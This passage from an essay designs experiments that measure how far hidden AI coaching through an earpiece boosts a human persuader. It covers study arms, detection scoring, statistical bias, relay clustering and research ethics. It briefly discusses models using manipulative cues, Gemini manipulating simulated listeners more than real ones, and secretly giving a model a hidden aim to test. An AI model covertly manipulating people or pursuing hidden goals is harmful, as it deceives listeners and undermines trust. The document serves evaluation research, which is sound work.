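The expert-fed arm is harder to set up, because a relay who hears a human voice in one conversation and a synthetic voice in the next will know which source he has. He may also speak better after hearing the human, whose stress and intonation he can copy. A researcher could instead read the lines into the earpiece, as in the echoborg studies. If the same researcher read both the model's lines and the expert's, the relay would not know whose they were. Reading the lines aloud adds a delay to both arms, so researchers would have to check that reply times were similar in each.

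### Four comparisons

Subtracting one arm's average from another's gives four measures:

| Measure | Calculation | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Relay uplift | Free relay minus unaided relay | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| Delivery effect | Word-for-word relay minus AI by voice | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Filter effect | Free relay minus word-for-word relay | 9 − 8 = 1 |
| Source effect | AI-fed relay minus expert-fed relay, both word for word | 8 − 7 = 1 |

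A developer who ran only the text chat would report that the model moved people 11 points further than a neutral conversation did. The coached fundraiser moves them 8 points further than a neutral conversation, but he would have moved them 5 points further without the model, so the model's coaching adds 3 points.

The table also breaks down the text chat's 3-point lead over the free relay. Moving from text to speech lowered the result by 2 points, having the fundraiser repeat the words lowered it by 2 more, and letting him choose his own words raised it by 1. This breakdown is useful to a developer because better earpieces might reduce the loss in delivery but wouldn't change the fundraiser's judgment.

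The filter effect could arise because a free relay can drop bad lines or because he can stop shadowing, which may make him sound more relaxed. Transcripts would help separate these two causes. If the free relays passed on nearly every line, but in their own words, their choice of which lines to drop can't explain much of the gain.

The neutral arm cancels out of all four measures, because subtracting its 1 point from both sides of a difference leaves the difference unchanged. Researchers need it only to tell whether an arm persuaded people at all, so it can be smaller than the others. For example, the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,528 people in its AI group and 341 in its control group.

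### Scoring detection

After the final rating and the donation, a researcher would ask each listener whether anything about the speaker had seemed unusual, then whether the speaker's words had seemed to be his own, and finally whether a machine might have supplied them. This order lets listeners mention a suspicion before the researcher suggests one. Hackenburg and colleagues never asked their participants whether they had talked to an AI, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Listeners in a detection study should therefore have only one conversation each.

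Suppose 30% of the listeners who met a coached speaker suspected that he had help (the *hit rate*), and 10% of those who met an unaided speaker suspected the same (the *false-alarm rate*). *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to combine the two rates in any task where people must tell two types of stimulus apart.

The theory treats each listener as having some impression of how odd the speaker is. These impressions follow a bell curve in each group, and a listener reports a suspicion if hers passes a certain threshold. The usual measure of how well listeners distinguish the two kinds of speaker is *d′* ("d prime"), the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. To calculate it, researchers convert each rate into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of cases below it:

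d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.10) = −0.524 − (−1.282) ≈ 0.76

A d′ of zero would mean that listeners suspected coached and unaided speakers equally often. With a d′ of 0.76, a listener who met one of each and had to pick the coached one would be right about 70% of the time. For comparison, a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30% give a d′ of 1.81 in a worked example from Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection*.

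d′ separates noticing from general wariness. If a scandal about AI earpieces led 90% of listeners to doubt coached speakers and 70% to doubt unaided ones, the hit rate would have tripled, but d′ would still be 0.76. Listeners would be catching more coached speakers only because they were more suspicious of everyone.

Small studies estimate d′ poorly. With 20 listeners in each group, the 95% interval around 0.76 would run from about −0.2 to 1.7, so the true value could be zero. With 500 in each group, it would run from about 0.6 to 0.9, ignoring differences between relays. If nobody in either group voices a suspicion, as happened in Corti and Gillespie's ten-minute conversations, researchers can't calculate d′ without a correction, because the z-score of a zero rate is infinite.

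### Why disclosure should be random

Among listeners to coached speakers, those who suspected help may have been harder to persuade from the start, so the difference between them and those who did not suspect it cannot be assumed to be the effect of noticing.

Suppose that half of all listeners are sceptics, who move 2 points whoever talks to them, and half are trusting people, who move 10. Coaching has no effect on anyone's opinion, and only sceptics suspect it. Of 100 people who meet a coached speaker, the 30 who suspect coaching move 2 points, and the other 70 move 7.7 points on average. The gap of almost 6 points arises because everyone who suspects coaching is a sceptic, not because suspicion makes the speaker less persuasive.

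Excluding everyone who suspected help doesn't solve the problem. Of 100 people who meet an unaided speaker, 10 sceptics suspect help, and the other 90 move 6.4 points on average. After these exclusions, the coached speaker appears 1.3 points more persuasive than the unaided one, because 30 sceptics were removed from the coached speaker's group and 10 from the unaided speaker's.

Statisticians call this *post-treatment bias*. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) show that the bias can go in either direction and be of any size, and that a larger sample does not remove it. They also found that 35 of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals risked this bias by excluding people or adjusting the results based on something the experiment could have changed.

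Researchers could ask about scepticism before the conversation instead, but the question itself may make listeners suspicious. Blackwell and colleagues describe this dilemma for survey experiments in general, and cite evidence that some effects of an earlier question can last for weeks. A questionnaire about general trust that doesn't mention AI, sent well in advance, would be safer than a question about earpieces on arrival.

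To learn how discovering the AI affects persuasion, researchers should randomly choose which listeners find out. Before the conversation, they could tell half of the word-for-word relay's listeners that an AI is supplying everything he says. Random assignment should make sceptics about equally common in both halves.

Random disclosure would also help to explain the delivery effect. In the invented example, listeners who were not told about the AI moved 8 points. Suppose those who were told moved 7, and those who knowingly talked to the AI by voice moved 10. Then putting a person between the model and the listener reduced the movement by 3 points, and hiding the model increased it by 1.

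The timing and wording of the disclosure matter too. A listener who finds out before the conversation can ask different questions, while one who finds out just before her final rating can only reconsider what she has heard. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, revealing a chatbot's purpose reduced its effect but a plain AI label did not, so some listeners should learn only that an AI is helping and others should also learn its purpose. Even then, the experiment would measure the effect of knowing about the AI, and a listener who only wonders whether the speaker is wearing an earpiece may react less strongly or be distracted.

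A more general notice would show whether warned listeners are better at detecting help. Researchers could tell a random half of the listeners in both the coached and unaided arms that some speakers in the study receive live help, which is true in either arm. They could then compare d′ between listeners who received the notice and those who didn't.

### How many relays?

Fifty people who talk to the same fundraiser do not provide fifty independent tests of coaching. If he is unusually charming, all fifty averages go up together. The *intraclass correlation* measures this as the share of the variation in listeners' results that comes from which relay they met. If it is 0.02, an assumed value, and each relay has 50 conversations, then:

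Design effect = 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98

The *design effect* is the factor by which this clustering reduces the value of the sample. With 20 relays, 1,000 conversations would be worth about 505 independent ones. Recruiting more relays helps much more than giving each of them more work:

| Relays | Conversations per relay | Total conversations | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent conversations |
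|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.98 | 505 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.98 | 671 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 1.38 | 725 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.18 | 847 |

However long they worked, 20 relays could never provide the equivalent of more than 1,000 independent conversations at this correlation (20 divided by 0.02).

It is unclear whether an intraclass correlation of 0.02 is realistic. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the human persuaders within each of their groups differed with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If listeners' changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points, the intraclass correlation would be only about 0.001, and clustering would hardly matter. But those persuaders were typing, and relays who speak face to face also differ in looks, voice and skill at shadowing, so the correlation could be higher for them.

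Two small self-experiments in Corti's thesis suggest how much the speaker can change a conversation. Ellen Choi, a researcher, supplied the answers for two applicants, a female fashion model and a male actor, in 20 mock job interviews at a multinational company. Nine of the ten interviewers who met the woman recommended hiring her, compared with six of the ten who met the man. The difference could be chance, but Choi also noticed that the man got more pointed questions. Corti argued for a deliberately bad survival plan through two men, aged 22 and 44. He felt that the groups, whose members were mostly in their twenties, asked the older man more questions and gave him more support. Both researchers knew who was speaking for them and adjusted what they said. A model without a camera couldn't adjust to the speaker's appearance, but it would still get different questions depending on who spoke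 for it.

Differences between relays affect the measured uplift less if the same people serve as both coached and unaided relays. A charming fundraiser then raises both averages, so his charm cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. This doesn't remove differences in how much each relay gains from coaching. It also doesn't help with the delivery effect, because the AI voice arm has no relay.

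If the same people are tested with and without AI help, they learn from the model. A fundraiser who has repeated its best argument for a week will remember it when he works unaided, which would make the uplift look too small. Researchers could reduce the problem by giving each relay AI help on some topics and none on others, and rotating the topics so that every topic appears in every arm. Relays could still carry over general habits, such as quoting more figures. Including a few relays who never receive AI help would show whether the others' unaided performance had changed.

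With 1,000 conversations per arm, separate relays in each arm, and the same assumed standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval around an uplift of 3 points would still run from about 0.5 to 5.5. Reliably finding a filter effect of 1 point would take about 6,300 independent listeners per arm. Adjusting for each listener's starting opinion, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, would somewhat narrow the interval and reduce the number of listeners needed. A team with a limited budget should probably put most of its listeners in the free and unaided relay arms, because those two arms are enough to measure relay uplift.

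### What to record

The system should keep a timed record of everything the model sent, and separate recordings of what the relay heard in his earpiece and what he said. Without the earpiece recording, researchers could blame the relay for dropping a line that never reached him.

Comparing the transcripts shows how many suggestions the relay used, how he changed them and how long he took. In the word-for-word arm, it also shows whether he repeated the words accurately. If he missed a quarter of the words, part of the delivery effect would be due to poor shadowing, and the filter effect would partly reflect the difference between two kinds of editing. Gillespie and Corti cite evidence that people imitate a speaker more closely when they shadow him than when they read a transcript aloud, which is a reason to use an earpiece instead of a screen in this arm.

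Researchers should check both the model's suggestions and the fundraiser's speech for manipulation, and separately count the manipulative cues he repeats, drops and adds. If the model sends 40 cues and he repeats 10 and adds 15 of his own, the model supplied only 10 of the 25 in his speech. Akbulut and colleagues validated their software for detecting such cues only on typed messages about public policy, so it would need new tests first. Because a spoken turn may combine three suggestions or contain half of one, counting cues per conversation would be fairer than measuring the share of messages that contain them.

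Evaluators also need to check both the model's output and the fundraiser's speech for false claims. Listeners can't do this checking, since in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The fundraiser may also turn a true statement into a false one. If the model sends "up to forty children" and he says "forty children", a fact-check of the model's output alone will miss the error.

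The relays should rate every topic themselves before their training, after their last conversation and again some weeks later. Comparing the topics where they had AI help with those where they didn't would show whether the model had changed their minds. To test a model with an aim of its own, researchers could secretly instruct it to favour one of two hospital funds. They would measure how often relays passed on the model's lines about that fund, whether they came to prefer it, and whether they mentioned it without the model suggesting it.

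Some listeners will leave before the final rating, probably more often in the typed chats than face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues lost 3.5% to 5% of their matched participants in each experiment, and the losses differed between groups in the first two experiments. They calculated how much the missing participants could have changed the result, and the AI's advantage remained even allowing for that. Researchers running a relay study should plan the same check from the start.

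Researchers should contact listeners again after a few weeks and after several months, because most of the AI's effect in those experiments had disappeared by the later follow-up. If listeners have already been told about the earpiece, a follow-up can only measure how much of the persuasion remains once they know. To measure the lasting effect of secret coaching, researchers would have to wait until after the last follow-up to tell them.

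### Consent and deception

Ethics guidelines disagree about whether withholding information counts as deception. The University of Edinburgh's *Guidance on Debriefing & Deception* (2024) defines deception as giving false information or intentionally misleading someone about a key aspect of the research, and holds that withholding information may or may not count. The University of Oxford's *Research Involving the Deception of Adult Participants* (2021) treats incomplete disclosure as deception. A hidden earpiece probably counts under either definition, because researchers rely on listeners to assume that the speaker's words are his own.

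Researchers can still avoid lying. Corti and Gillespie presented their speaker as another volunteer. A relay study could instead introduce the speaker as a trained speaker who works for the researchers, which is true in every relay arm. The consent form could add that software will record and process the conversation, and that the researchers can't explain some features of the study until the end. Milgram planned to tell his participants something similar, according to notes Corti found. This wording may make listeners more suspicious, but the effect should be equal in the coached and unaided arms.

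Under Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, the ethics board may approve incomplete consent only if the research involves no more than minimal risk, does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and could not practicably be done with full consent. Researchers must also explain the study afterwards whenever possible. The third condition limits what researchers can hide. They would need to hide the earpiece from at least some listeners to measure detection, but they could compare two sets of instructions for the model with listeners who know about it.

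The requirement of minimal risk limits the choice of topics. Researchers could easily defend a conversation about a bike lane or a £1 donation, but not one that steers people away from a medicine they need, even with a thorough explanation afterwards. They also could not secretly coach real fundraisers and test them on real donors. Corti argues that covert relays in public would be acceptable only if the encounters were brief and almost certainly harmless, and people could easily walk away.

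Encouragingly, none of the 134 people whom Corti and his colleagues deceived in the studies for his thesis objected when they learned the truth. But nobody had tried to persuade those people of anything, and a listener who has given money may feel differently. In the echoborg studies, the researcher asked for objections aloud, which may have discouraged complaints. Hearing no objections from 134 people is also consistent with a true objection rate of up to about 3%.

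The ethics board required Corti to stop the experiment and review it if even one participant objected. That rule makes sense for a pilot, but in a study with thousands of deceived listeners, an objection is nearly certain even if only one person in 200 minds. For the main study, researchers and the board would have to agree in advance which complaints should stop it immediately and which should lead to a review while it continues. Continuing after a complaint is still uncomfortable, because Corti notes a British Psychological Society principle that if one participant finds the deception unethical, it was unethical for that person, whatever the other listeners thought.

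*Debriefing*, the explanation given afterwards, has to do more in a persuasion study than in Corti's, because listeners may leave with false beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed people with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check their understanding. A relay study should also correct any false claims listeners heard, including those the speaker added, and let them withdraw their data and take back their donations. According to Corti, the American Psychological Association's code requires researchers to explain a deception as early as is feasible, and no later than the end of data collection. A team that wanted to delay debriefing until a one-week follow-up would have to convince its ethics board that doing it earlier was not feasible.

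The relays need protection too. A fundraiser may be asked to repeat something he thinks is false or unkind, and may regret it later. He should be free to stay silent, and researchers should record each refusal as a result. If the model has a secret aim, the researchers are deceiving him as well as the listener, so he also needs a debriefing. Corti advises researchers to tell human sources what they must not make a relay say. Instructions alone are not enough for a language model, so someone should monitor its suggestions and be able to cut off the earpiece.

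Recordings of successful persuasion can be risky to share. The UK AI Security Institute did not allow Hackenburg and colleagues to share most of their transcripts, because the transcripts often contained personal information and, if marked with their effect on opinion, could help someone train a more persuasive model. A relay study would produce similar material, along with recordings of people's voices. Its researchers could publish the measurements and keep the recordings private, though this would make it harder for others to check how they scored manipulation.

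### Cheaper substitutes

If 20 relays each held 50 conversations in each of the four persuasive relay arms, each would hold 200 in total. At half an hour per conversation, including the questionnaires, each relay would work 100 hours. Few developers would do this for every new model.

*Simulated relays* would cost the least. One language model would supply advice, a second would play the fundraiser and a third the donor. Developers could run thousands of these conversations overnight to find faults in the software or see which tactics a new model tries. But the simulation leaves out the reactions of a real fundraiser and a real donor, which are the ones that matter. The second model might accept lines that would embarrass a real fundraiser, and the simulation doesn't reproduce the difficulty of listening to an earpiece while someone is looking at you. Gemini also used more manipulation with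 simulated listeners than with real ones. A relay uplift calculated this way would mostly reflect how the developers had told the models to behave.

*Text relays* keep human persuaders and listeners. Volunteers would try to persuade strangers in a typed chat, some with a panel of AI suggestions that they could send, edit or ignore. Hackenburg and colleagues' platform already matches persuaders with listeners in real time. Experiments on it prevented persuaders from pasting in AI-written text, and letting a random half of them do so would directly estimate relay uplift in text. Hundreds of relays could take part from home, which would largely solve the clustering problem. This method leaves out the face, the voice and the strain of listening while talking, and would probably overestimate how many suggestions people pass on.

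A *throttled AI*, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues limited to a debater's speed and message length, needs no human relay. It shows how much less persuasive a model is when it has to be brief and slow, but it leaves out the relay's choices and mistakes and any trust the listener has in the relay. To measure uplift, researchers would also have to compare it with unaided human persuaders and assume that a person could deliver its messages intact.

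Text relays seem the best compromise for routine testing, because they are the only one of these substitutes in which a real person decides what to pass on to another real person. A smaller spoken study, repeated whenever models or earpieces change substantially, could check how well the text results predict results in speech. If the uplift in speech were consistently about half the uplift in text, for instance, developers could usually run only the text version and halve the uplift they measured. They would first have to run both versions at least a few times to find out whether the ratio was stable.
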